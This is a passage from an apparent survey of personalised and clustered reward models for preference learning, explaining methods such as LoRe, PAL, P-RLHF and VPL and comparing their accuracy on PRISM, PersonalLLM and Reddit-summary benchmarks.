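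For example, suppose developers want to know how often each person prefers the longer of two answers, and the true rates are close to 50%. With 10 choices from one person, the estimate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. If 50 people in a cluster make 10 choices each, developers can estimate the cluster's average to within about 2 points. If members typically differ from that average by 10 points, using it for everyone gives errors of about 10 points instead of 16. The advantage disappears once each person has made 25 choices, and with 100 choices, an estimate from one person's choices alone is typically off by only 5 points.

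Park and colleagues' algorithm gives each person the cluster that makes their choices most likely. They measure what a person loses by using the cluster's reward function instead of their own best-fitting one, and prove that the average loss per choice is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{dK\log(N/K)}{N}} \;+\; \text{average discrepancy}$$

Here N is the number of choices per person, K is the number of clusters, d is the number of weights in a reward function, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The discrepancy measures how far a person's choices differ from those of the whole cluster. Adding clusters makes the square-root terms larger but can reduce the discrepancy by making each cluster more uniform. Collecting more choices from each person shrinks the square-root terms but not the discrepancy, so in this formula disagreement inside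 a cluster is a lasting drawback of grouping people.

The proof doesn't establish that clustering beats fully personalised models. Its guarantee is weaker than the one Park and colleagues prove for their personalised method, and adding more people doesn't improve the terms shown above. Park and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the proof technique, which has to cover every possible way of sorting people into clusters.

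In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) tried a similar approach with 21 real annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They used learned user embeddings to divide the annotators into two groups. The groups' reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three figures are so close to guessing that the experiment offers little support for either clustering or pooling.

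Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend discrete types as an approximation that is common in psychology and economics, and that is easier to interpret and to estimate from limited data. On this view, a cluster only has to predict its members' choices better than the alternatives would with the same data, and doesn't have to correspond to a real social group.

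Developers may also want a small number of models so that they can check each one before release. Such checks are especially important for robots, because a badly trained policy could cause physical harm. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a method called PREC for this purpose. PREC first learns to represent robot movements from recordings pooled across users, without using anyone's preferences. It then clusters users by their "good" or "bad" labels and fits a reward model to each cluster. PREC therefore doesn't have to learn how movements resemble one another from each user's few labels, some of which are mistaken.

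In simulated locomotion tasks with sparse and noisy feedback, PREC served users better overall than either a single policy or a separate policy for each user. The comparison with separate policies fits Park and colleagues' argument, since a policy trained on a few unreliable labels may suit its user worse than one trained on the labels of similar people. This advantage depends on each user providing little data, but checking a separate policy for every user is a burden however much data they provide.

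## How do personalised reward models work, and what do they still treat as noise?

Fitting a separate reward model to each person would avoid grouping people, but hardly anyone makes enough comparisons for that. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that it typically takes thousands. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, contains far fewer per person. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) set aside half of each PRISM participant's conversations for testing, which left fewer than four training examples per person.

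Personalised methods get round this by sharing most of the reward model between people and estimating only a few numbers for each person. Recommender systems similarly predict whether someone will like a film from a few of that person's ratings and many ratings by others. Bose and colleagues represent each answer by 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model. Weighting every number separately for each person would require 4,096 weights per person, whereas weighting six shared features would require only six. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with 40 choices per person, using more than six features brought little further improvement.

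### Weighted sums of shared features

LoRe, the PReF method of Shenfeld and colleagues, and the reward-feature models that Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* all use the same basic formula:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here φ_k(x, y) is answer y's score on feature k, which is the same for everyone, and w_ik is the weight person i gives that feature. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that person's own rewards.

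Suppose the two features are brevity and detail. A short answer scores 3 for brevity and 1 for detail, and a long answer scores 1 for brevity and 3 for detail. Ana and Ben weight the features differently.

| Person | Weight on brevity | Weight on detail | Reward for short answer | Reward for long answer | Chance of choosing short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 77% |
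| Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 31% |

The feature scores are the same for both people, but Ana's weights put the short answer first and Ben's put the long one first. If half of the population were like Ana and half like Ben, people would choose the short answer 54% of the time. A pooled model would then score it 0.16 higher than the long one, which is the wrong order for Ben. The personalised model can also represent people anywhere between Ana and Ben. For example, someone who gave each feature a weight of 0.5 would be equally likely to choose either answer.

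LoRe requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so they describe only relative priorities. PReF and reward-feature models allow weights of any size, including negative ones. Doubling both of Ana's weights would raise her chance of choosing the short answer from 77% to 92% without changing which answer she prefers. The size of the weights can therefore show how consistently a person chooses, as well as what they value.

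### Where the features come from

Developers fit the features and the annotators' weights together, so they don't have to name the features in advance. They do this by minimising the ordinary preference loss, calculated with each annotator's own rewards. They need only anonymous identifiers that link each annotator's choices.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether the model needs the identifiers while it is learning its features. They trained an ordinary reward model without them, then fitted personal weights to its internal features. This predicted new users' choices no better than the ordinary model did, probably because a feature that half of people like and half dislike doesn't help predict pooled choices, so ordinary training does little to make the model represent it.

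The learned features may not match any trait people would recognise, because many different sets of features, each with suitably adjusted weights, give exactly the same predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label their features by looking at the answers with the highest and lowest scores. One label was "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resembled a trait they had given some of their simulated users. Reading a person's values directly from the weights is risky without a check like this.

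Developers also have to decide whether to collect many choices from a few annotators or a few choices from many. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss on new people. With many annotators, it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where m is the number of annotators, n the number of choices from each, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. V_within is how much the loss varies across one person's choices, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More choices per annotator reduce only the first term, while more annotators reduce both.

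Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01, and developers can collect 1,000 choices in total. The bound is nearly three times as large with 10 annotators making 100 choices each as with 100 annotators making 10 each. It is lowest when 1,000 people make one choice each. But one choice per person can't reveal hidden groups with opposite tastes, as Chidambaram and colleagues showed. The bound only concerns how well the training loss predicts the loss on new people, so it doesn't guarantee that the model has learned what any one person wants. A personalised model needs many annotators and several choices from each.

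### Estimating a new person's weights

For a new person, developers keep the features fixed and find the weights that best explain the person's choices:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{j} -\log\sigma\Big(w\cdot\big(\phi(x_j,y_{w,j})-\phi(x_j,y_{l,j})\big)\Big)$$

The sum covers the person's choices, where y_w,j is the preferred answer and y_l,j the rejected one in the j-th pair. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical problem in which the fitting can't get stuck in a false optimum. In tests with simulated users, Barreto and colleagues adapted a model well with 30 choices.

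In the example with brevity and detail, LoRe estimates only one number, the weight w on brevity, because the weight on detail is 1 − w. The short answer's reward exceeds the long one's by 4w − 2. Suppose a new person compares four pairs like this one and chooses the short answer three times. The best fit makes σ(4w − 2) equal to 0.75, so w is 0.77, close to Ana's weight.

Four choices are weak evidence, however. Someone with exactly Ben's tastes would have about a 9% chance of choosing the short answer at least three times out of four.

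If the new person chose the short answer all four times, LoRe would give brevity a weight of 1, the highest it allows, and predict an 88% chance of another short answer. Without this limit, the weights would keep growing and the prediction would approach 100%. PReF prevents this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{c}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$$

With c set to 1, the prediction for this person is 92%, and with c set to 10 it is 71%. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, where every answer has the same reward and the prediction for each choice is 50%.

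Developers can also learn more from each choice by asking better questions. If the answers in someone's first four comparisons differed only in length, a fifth comparison about length would add less than one about formality. PReF adds up the information that earlier questions gave about each combination of features, then generates a pair of answers that differ along the combination with the least information. Fifteen questions chosen this way achieved as much as more than 40 random ones.

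### Mixtures of prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from an older idea in psychology, the ideal point model. In this model, each person has a favourite position in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. PAL builds the person's ideal point a_i from K prototypes p_k that everyone shares:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k, \qquad P_i(A \succ B) = h\Big(\lVert f(B)-f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(A)-f(a_i)\rVert^2\Big)$$

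The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The function f converts answers and ideal points into a space where distance reflects human judgement, and h is any increasing function that gives the closer answer more than a 50% chance of being preferred. Training finds f, the prototypes and the weights together. For a new person, developers estimate only the weights.

Suppose the space is a scale of length from 0 to 10, with a concise prototype at 2 and a detailed one at 8. A person who weights the two equally has an ideal point of 5, so they prefer a medium answer to either extreme. A single linear weight on length couldn't represent this preference, because it would always give the highest score to the longest or the shortest answer. A feature-based model would need an extra feature that scores medium answers highest.

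But a person's ideal point can't combine one prototype's tone with another's length. Suppose one prototype is formal and short, the other is informal and long, and a person likes formal, long answers. Every mixture of the two prototypes lies on the line between them, so a longer mixture is also less formal. PAL would need another prototype to represent this person. A feature-based model could do so with separate features for tone and length.

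Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, so a person can prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to essay prompts. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of a weighted sum of shared features.

### Learned user embeddings

P-RLHF, which Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) introduce in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, doesn't limit a person's influence to weights on a list of features. Each person u has a user embedding,

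$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

where e_0 is common to everyone and o_u is the person's own offset. The embedding goes in front of the prompt and answer, as if it were an extra word, so it can affect everything the reward model does with the text that follows. The same approach works with DPO, where the embedding goes in front of the prompt and changes what the policy writes.

An alternative version builds each person's embedding from K shared vectors, using weights specific to that person. Clustering is the special case where each person's weight is all on one vector, and people with the same vector form a cluster. Allowing weights between 0 and 1 lets a person's embedding combine several vectors, so people no longer have to fall into discrete groups.

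The training loss has two parts:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,e_u)-r(x,y_l,e_u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,e_0)-r(x,y_l,e_0)\big)\Big]$$

The first part predicts each choice with the embedding of the person who made it. The second predicts the same choice with the common embedding, as if that person were unknown. With α at 1, training uses only the first part, and lowering α gives more weight to what people have in common.

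Li and colleagues tested this on ten annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. With α at 1, the personalised reward model predicted 58.6% of their choices, while an ordinary reward model predicted 60.3%. With α at 0.5, the personalised model predicted 61.7%. The model therefore benefited from the common part even though these annotators had made more than 2,000 choices each on average, far more than most users would provide.

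A new user receives e_0, so the system treats them as typical until it learns more about them. In this version of P-RLHF, that would require training a new offset.

### A hidden variable inferred from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, adapts to new people without any further training. A network called an encoder reads a few of a person's choices and produces a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that stands for the person's tastes. The reward model then scores answers using z. Developers train both networks together by maximising

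$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\,|\,\text{choices})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

In this formula, q is the encoder's distribution for one person, and p is the prior, the distribution the method assumes for everyone before it has any of their choices. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises moving a person's distribution away from the prior, so a move helps only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

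In a simplified case, z has only two possible values, one for people like Ana and one for people like Ben, and both are equally common. A new person then has a 54% chance of choosing the short answer. After one such choice, the probability that the person is like Ana rises to 71%, and the predicted chance of another short answer rises to 64%. After four such choices, these figures are 97% and 76%. In the full method, z varies continuously, and the encoder learns to approximate this calculation.

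VPL also has to put different people's rewards on the same scale before it trains a policy, because preference pairs don't fix the size of anyone's rewards. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to the others. This average is the person's Borda count, in the form that Siththaranjan and colleagues use. Every reward then lies between 0 and 1, but some information about how strongly each person feels is lost.

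An encoder is fast, but it may stop improving as a person makes more choices. Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL did no better with 20 choices than with 10, while PReF, which refits the weights each time, kept improving.

### The pull towards the average

When a person has provided little data, several of these designs make predictions close to those for a typical person. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It comes from the prior in VPL and from the common embedding in P-RLHF. PAL can start a new user at the average ideal point of its training users. PReF's penalty pulls predictions towards indifference rather than towards the average person.

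Suppose that people choose the shorter of two answers half of the time on average, and that individual rates typically differ from this by 10 percentage points. Someone makes 10 choices and picks the shorter answer nine times. A model that used only this person's choices would predict a rate of 90%. The best estimate combines the two sources:

$$\text{estimate} = b\times\text{person's own rate} + (1-b)\times\text{average rate}, \qquad b=\frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people}+\text{sampling variance}}$$

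The sampling variance measures how much a person's observed rate would vary by chance, and it falls as the number of choices grows. If the observed rate is 90% over 10 choices, b is about 0.29 and the estimate is 62%. If it is 90% over 100 choices, b is about 0.81 and the estimate is 82%.

Shrinkage improves accuracy overall. With 10 choices, combining the two sources gives a typical error of about 8 points, compared with about 10 for the average rate alone and 16 for the person's own choices alone. Even with 100 choices, the combination is slightly more accurate than the person's own choices alone.

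However, most of the error falls on people with unusual tastes. If someone really prefers the shorter answer 90% of the time, a prediction of 62% is badly wrong, and the formula has in effect treated most of that person's difference from the average as luck. This comes close to Pan and colleagues' charge that such methods treat disagreement as noise. But the error shrinks as the person makes more choices, unlike the error in a pooled model or the error from disagreement inside a cluster.

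### Learning from even fewer choices

Research in 2026 has concentrated on users about whom there is very little data. *PerSPL* (2026) sorts earlier methods by what they personalise. Some, such as P-RLHF and VPL, give a shared reward model extra input about the user. Others, such as LoRe, give each user a few parameters of their own. Meta-learning methods train a starting point from which the model can adapt to any user in a few steps.

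*One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning and reports that its advantage over other methods is largest when new users have made very few choices, while LoRe improves noticeably only with more data. After such short adaptation, the result still depends heavily on the starting point, so this is another form of shrinkage.

Different groups of users can have different starting points. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) trains a small model that adjusts a language model's answers to each user's priorities, such as helpfulness or honesty. When users have opposing priorities, changes that help one can harm another. The method therefore groups users whose changes are compatible, learns a starting point for each group, and then adapts it to each user with about 20 examples. In a preliminary test with 15 users, this scored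 0.820 on a combined measure of the trade-offs between helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, compared with 0.728 for training on each user's data alone.

This method uses discrete groups, but users can move away from their group's starting point. They move further as they provide more data, so with only 20 examples the group can still influence what they receive.

PerSPL tries to give the model more data about each user by automatically assigning preferences to answers the user hasn't compared. These labels are guesses about the user's tastes, so if the user's first few choices misrepresent those tastes, the added labels could reinforce the mistake.

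Another approach tracks how uncertain each estimate is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier feature-based methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and as single values. In the example of the four choices, a weight of 0.77 on brevity looks precise, but someone with the opposite tastes could easily have made the same choices. The paper instead uses patterns shared between users and represents each user's weights as a distribution.

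Adapting to a few choices can also make predictions worse. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested reward models on simulated users with 50 examples each. Two models that combine several specialised sub-models became less accurate after adapting. A simpler ensemble did better, probably because its way of adapting was simpler.

### Do the two charges apply?

These models don't have to sort people into discrete groups, because feature weights, mixtures and embeddings can all vary continuously, so no two people need to have the same values. But the experiments often don't use this flexibility. Poddar and colleagues tested VPL's language models on two or four types of simulated user, and the hidden variable formed a cluster for each of the two types they plotted. In the LoRe experiments, some of the simulated users had tastes almost identical to one of ten existing reward models. Success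 on such data shows that a method can recover types, but it is weaker evidence that the method can model people who fall between them.

These models are mainly meant to represent differences between people, so the charge that they treat disagreement as noise also misses their main purpose. Chen and colleagues write that people's preferences are "not just noisy perturbations of a universal model", and Poddar and colleagues say they are mainly interested in differences between people, each of whom may be perfectly rational, rather than in inconsistency. When Ana and Ben choose differently, the model attributes most of the disagreement to differences in their weights.

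However, the model can only represent differences that its shared features cover. Suppose Ana usually prefers short answers but likes long ones if they are funny. If the features include only brevity and detail, her choice of a long, funny answer looks random. Adding features reduces this problem, and Barreto and colleagues found that a model with at least 32 learned features performed almost equally well with similar and very varied simulated raters. But each added feature requires estimating another weight from the same few choices.

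Personalised reward models still treat inconsistency in one person's choices as noise, by design. The model gives Ana a 23% chance of choosing the long answer and treats those choices as random. Some may be misclicks, and others may come from hesitation between two answers she likes almost equally. Her choices may also depend on her situation, for example if she wants short answers on her phone and detailed ones at work. The reward model can't tell these situations apart unless the prompt reveals which one she is in.

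A change of mind causes a similar problem. Suppose Ana chooses the short answer 20 times and then, after taking up a subject seriously, chooses the long one 20 times. The loss ignores the order of her choices, so the best fit gives the two answers equal rewards and predicts a 50% chance of each. The model can't distinguish her from someone who picked at random all 40 times. This repeats the pooled model's error, but by averaging over one person's past and present tastes instead of over different people.

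VPL's distribution for the hidden variable doesn't solve this, because its spread represents uncertainty about what a person's tastes are. Like the uncertainty in EM-DPO's membership probabilities, it should shrink as the person makes more choices, even if they remain torn between two kinds of answer.

Barreto and colleagues use a simple game to show how much knowing the user can help. A system picks one of two answers and succeeds if the user prefers it. Whether a system should always give people what they prefer is a separate question. If 51% of people always prefer A and 49% always prefer B, a system that treats everyone alike can succeed at most 51% of the time, while one that knows each user's taste can succeed every time. But if every person prefers A on 51% of occasions and B on the rest, knowing who the user is doesn't help.

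Developers can't tell from a personalised model's errors which of these situations applies, so they would still need to repeat some questions. If Ana made an exception for the same long answer again, that would suggest a taste the features had missed, while a different choice would suggest hesitation or a change of mind.

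## How well do clustered and personalised models predict real people?

To test a personalised reward model, researchers hold back some of a person's choices and count how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing would score 50%, so the useful comparison is with a pooled model trained on the same people. Personalised models often win by seven percentage points or more when researchers invent the users, but with real users the lead is usually a few points at most, and sometimes the pooled model wins.

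### Three kinds of test user

Some test users are simulated with a formula. PersonalLLM, a widely used dataset, contains answers that ten existing reward models have scored. Researchers create a user by drawing ten random weights, one for each reward model, and the user always prefers the answer with the highest weighted score. Other datasets apply weights to ratings of qualities such as helpfulness.

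Other test users are simulated by language models. GPT-4 simulated the annotators in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, and the PERSONA dataset uses language models as judges to extend PRISM's human data. These users' choices are the model's predictions of what such people would choose. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population.

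Data on real people's choices come mainly from annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, participants in PRISM, and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. Few of these people made many choices, so researchers still publish methods tested only on invented users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, tests its method on PersonalLLM and two datasets that construct users from different qualities of an answer.

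### Why invented users make clustering look good

Clustering works best when a population consists of a few types of people with opposite tastes, whose choices are always consistent. If half of users always choose the longer answer and half always choose the shorter one, seeing one choice from a person raises the accuracy of predicting their later choices from 50% to 100%.

Now suppose the two groups choose the longer answer 60% and 40% of the time. A guess at a person's group based on ten choices is right 73% of the time, and predictions based on that guess are right 55% of the time. Even knowing every person's group would raise accuracy only to 60%.

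Bose and colleagues varied how closely each of PersonalLLM's users matched just one of the ten reward models. LoRe beat the pooled model by 7.4 points when almost every user matched one reward model, by 6.6 points when users' tastes were slightly more mixed, and by 2.8 points in the most mixed setting. Even in that setting, a typical user's weights were about as concentrated as an equal mix of two reward models, so the test included few users with broadly mixed tastes.

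### Eight methods and three levels of disagreement

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets that differ in how much their users disagree. P-SOUPS has six invented users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, eight reward models stand in for users. The third dataset contains the choices of the five annotators who compared the most Reddit summaries.

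| Measure of disagreement | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often each user agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |

Two of the eight methods don't personalise. One is an existing reward model with no further training, and the other is a pooled model, which Dong and colleagues describe as trained on aggregated labels such as majority votes. The others include a separate reward model for each user, a shared model that reads the user's ID as part of the prompt, P-RLHF and VPL. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small network to predict a person's choices from earlier ones. The retrieval method shows a language model the user's three most relevant past choices and asks it to predict the next. The table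 gives each method's accuracy with the largest training set.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| P-RLHF | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Retrieval | 48% | 51% | 49% |

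P-RLHF did best on every dataset, but its lead over the pooled model was 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and only 4 on the Reddit summaries. The pooled model was bound to fail on P-SOUPS because the users' preferences in that dataset cancel out. Even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match each user only 51–59% of the time.

On the Reddit summaries, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match each annotator at least 81% of the time, while the pooled model reached 64%. About half of the pooled model's errors were therefore not caused by treating the annotators alike. A better shared model could in principle improve accuracy more than personalisation did, although some of the majority's choices may be impossible to predict from the text.

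### A minority user and new users

One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while a separate model reached 71%. Separate models improved accuracy by 15 and 16 points for two other users and by 2 to 4 points for another three, but did slightly worse than the pooled model for the remaining two. The first user accounted for about half of the total net gain.

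A model can have good average accuracy and still predict a minority user poorly. P-RLHF had the best average but reached only 57% for the minority user, perhaps because it learns partly from what users have in common. GPO reached 81% for the same user but fell below 50% for two others. VPL's accuracy was identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, so it had apparently learned nothing about their differences.

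Dong and colleagues also tested predictions for new PersonalLLM users. GPO predicted their choices with 83% accuracy after 30 examples and 85% after 100, matching separate models trained on a full set of data. Giving each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user, which resembles assigning them to a cluster, was 73–75% accurate, about the same as the pooled model's 74%. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's choices gave 71–73%. However, GPO did worse than the pooled model on the Reddit summaries, so its success with new users may depend on how regular PersonalLLM's users are.

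### Does personalisation make models less safe?

Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability or safety when a model adapts to individuals. They measured it with RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The questions cover safety, reasoning and ordinary conversation. Before further training, their reward model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning.

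| Further training data | Safety, pooled | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

Separate models trained on the invented users' preferences lost safety and reasoning ability, but the pooled model lost more in every case. The loss seems to come mainly from further training on these preferences, whether or not the model personalises. Separate models trained on the real annotators' choices lost neither safety nor reasoning ability.

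### What PRISM can and can't test

PRISM is the main source of data on real people's preferences among chatbot answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants, including census-representative samples from Britain and the United States, completed a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored 68,371 answers. The study encouraged prompts about values and controversial subjects, on which people often disagree. *PEARL* (2026) calls PRISM the only public dataset in which the same person scores several models' answers to one prompt and also reports their preferences in a survey.

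Researchers turn PRISM's scores into preference pairs by comparing answers to the same prompt. This produces only about 20 pairs per participant, according to *EXACT* (2026), and several often come from one conversation. Participants also used different prompts, as Shenfeld and colleagues note, so researchers can't use PRISM to measure directly how often two people disagree about the same pair or which participants usually side with a minority.

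Scores can exaggerate disagreement. *PEARL* cites the standard deviation of participants' average scores, 11.5 points, as evidence of substantial disagreement. But someone who scores two answers 80 and 60 prefers the same answer as someone who scores them 60 and 40. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusted a pooled reward model to each participant's use of the scale, which reduced its typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Its accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which answer scores higher.

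Raj also checked whether six traits, including age, education and political orientation, explained how participants used the scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in participants' baseline scores. Clustering people by these traits would therefore capture little of this variation, but the test doesn't show whether the traits predict which answers people prefer.

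### Personalised and pooled models on PRISM

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe beat a pooled model on PRISM by 8.5 points. *One Adapts to Any* later tested LoRe and several other methods on almost the same participants, with a similar data split.

| Method | Accuracy in the LoRe paper (2025) | Accuracy in the later comparison (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% |
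| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| Meta-learning | not tested | 64.9% |

In the later comparison, LoRe did worse than the pooled model. Both papers averaged their results over 20 random divisions of the participants, so chance can't easily explain an eight-point difference. The difference probably comes from how each team trained or tested the models. The later paper's meta-learning method beat the pooled model by 0.5 points when both used the same text representations. The method reached 65.3% with newer representations, but the pooled model didn't use them.

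Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, selected 723 PRISM participants and 131 Chatbot Arena users for their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench. They kept prompts that seemed to call for a personal answer and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. When all the models were built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, the pooled reward model predicted 64.3% of the PRISM choices, VPL 58.2%, GPO 56.5% and PAL 54.2%. The pooled model had the advantage of also learning from data that the filters had removed.

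Ryan and colleagues then added a written description of each user to the pooled model's input. On PRISM, this lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it from 63.5% to 64.0% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Both changes are within the margin of error.

Raj's pooled model also predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 participants it hadn't seen in training. Three teams therefore reached about 64% without personalisation, and only the LoRe paper reports a personalised model far above that level. These comparisons didn't include methods that place each person in one cluster, such as EM-DPO. The closest method they did include was PAL, which describes people as mixtures of shared prototypes, and it did worse than the pooled model in both later tests.

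### Newer benchmarks

*PerSPL* tested its method, which also learns from answers that nobody has compared, against seven others. With 25 labelled pairs from each Chatbot Arena user, the method predicted 83.0% of choices, compared with 80.3% for a pooled model, 81.3% for LoRe and 80.7% for meta-learning. For new users with 12 pairs each, it predicted 81.0% and the pooled model 78.1%. PerSPL's results varied by two to three points between runs, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

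PerSPL's lead over the pooled model looks larger on the Reddit summaries, at 70.7% against 63.2% with 100 choices from each training annotator. But the pooled model's score varies a lot between papers. With the same number of choices, it was 60.0% in the LoRe paper and 67.8% in *One Adapts to Any*. PerSPL would lead the strongest of these pooled models by about three points, although the papers divided the annotators differently.

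*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 real questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted covered. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the items on the list and one that avoided them. Five annotators then checked the answers against the lists, so the labels record whether an answer met the asker's stated needs rather than which answer the asker chose.

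The best score was 75.9%, which Gemini-3-Flash achieved on lifestyle questions without any information about the user. Judging general quality may have helped, because annotators rated the rejected answers as somewhat less helpful. Among reward models trained for the task, VPL and GPO beat the pooled model by 6 to 10 points on questions about lifestyle and society but did slightly worse than it on art. PAL scored close to chance throughout. These results are better evidence that models can use a person's stated needs than that they can infer tastes from past choices.

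*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) asked people to rate personalised answers and trained several reward models on the ratings. The models' scores reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. Even trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and the paper argues that the person an answer is meant for should ultimately judge it.

### How accurate could any model be?

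An accuracy of 64% on PRISM could mean that the model is poor or that people are hard to predict. Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and how consistent people are with themselves. Their invented users were perfectly consistent, but the researchers had no repeated judgements from the Reddit annotators, so they could only suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9.

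A model can predict people's choices more accurately than people repeat them. In the repeat test described earlier, people made the same choice again 68% of the time. They might have had firm favourites on 36% of pairs and picked at random on the rest, in which case the best possible model would also be right 68% of the time. But they might instead have picked their usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair, and then the best possible model would be right 80% of the time.

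If PRISM participants were about as consistent, a pooled model at 64% would leave 4 to 16 points to gain. A better pooled model could also close some of that gap, so personalisation would account for only part of it. The estimate is rough because the consistency rate comes from a small study of other people.

### Who gains, and after how many choices?

With roughly 20 pairs per PRISM participant, most methods predict no better than a pooled model, and the best reliable gain is about half a point. Training a separate reward model for each participant on so few pairs works badly. When *EXACT* did this for ten participants, average accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the language model.

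Examples of a person's choices improve predictions more when the model hasn't already learned from many other people. Ryan and colleagues asked an untrained AI judge to predict Chatbot Arena users' choices and gave it between 2 and 15 examples from each user. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points per example. The largest model reached 56.7% without examples and 62.0% with them. A pooled reward model of the same size reached 71.5%.

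In *One Adapts to Any*, meta-learning beat the pooled model by one to two points with 100 to 150 choices from each Reddit annotator. Dong and colleagues used much larger training sets, and the sizes they give are probably per annotator.

| Training choices, Reddit summaries | Pooled model | Separate models | P-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

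P-RLHF needed more than 1,000 choices to overtake the pooled model, and separate models gained no lasting advantage even with 35,000. The annotators all judged summaries and agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time, so personalisation might help with fewer choices when people's tastes vary more.

People who often disagree with the majority should gain most from personalisation, but the evidence for this comes from invented users. None of the five Reddit annotators was in the minority overall. *One Adapts to Any* reports an average accuracy of 38% for the tenth of PRISM participants whose choices its method predicted worst, but those participants didn't necessarily have unusual tastes. If a model predicted everyone's choices with 65% accuracy and each person had ten test choices, the worst tenth would average about 37% by chance. To find out whether personalisation helps real minorities,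 researchers would need many people to judge the same pairs, and enough choices from each person to distinguish unusual tastes from chance.

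## How do voting-based methods work, and what happens to minority votes?
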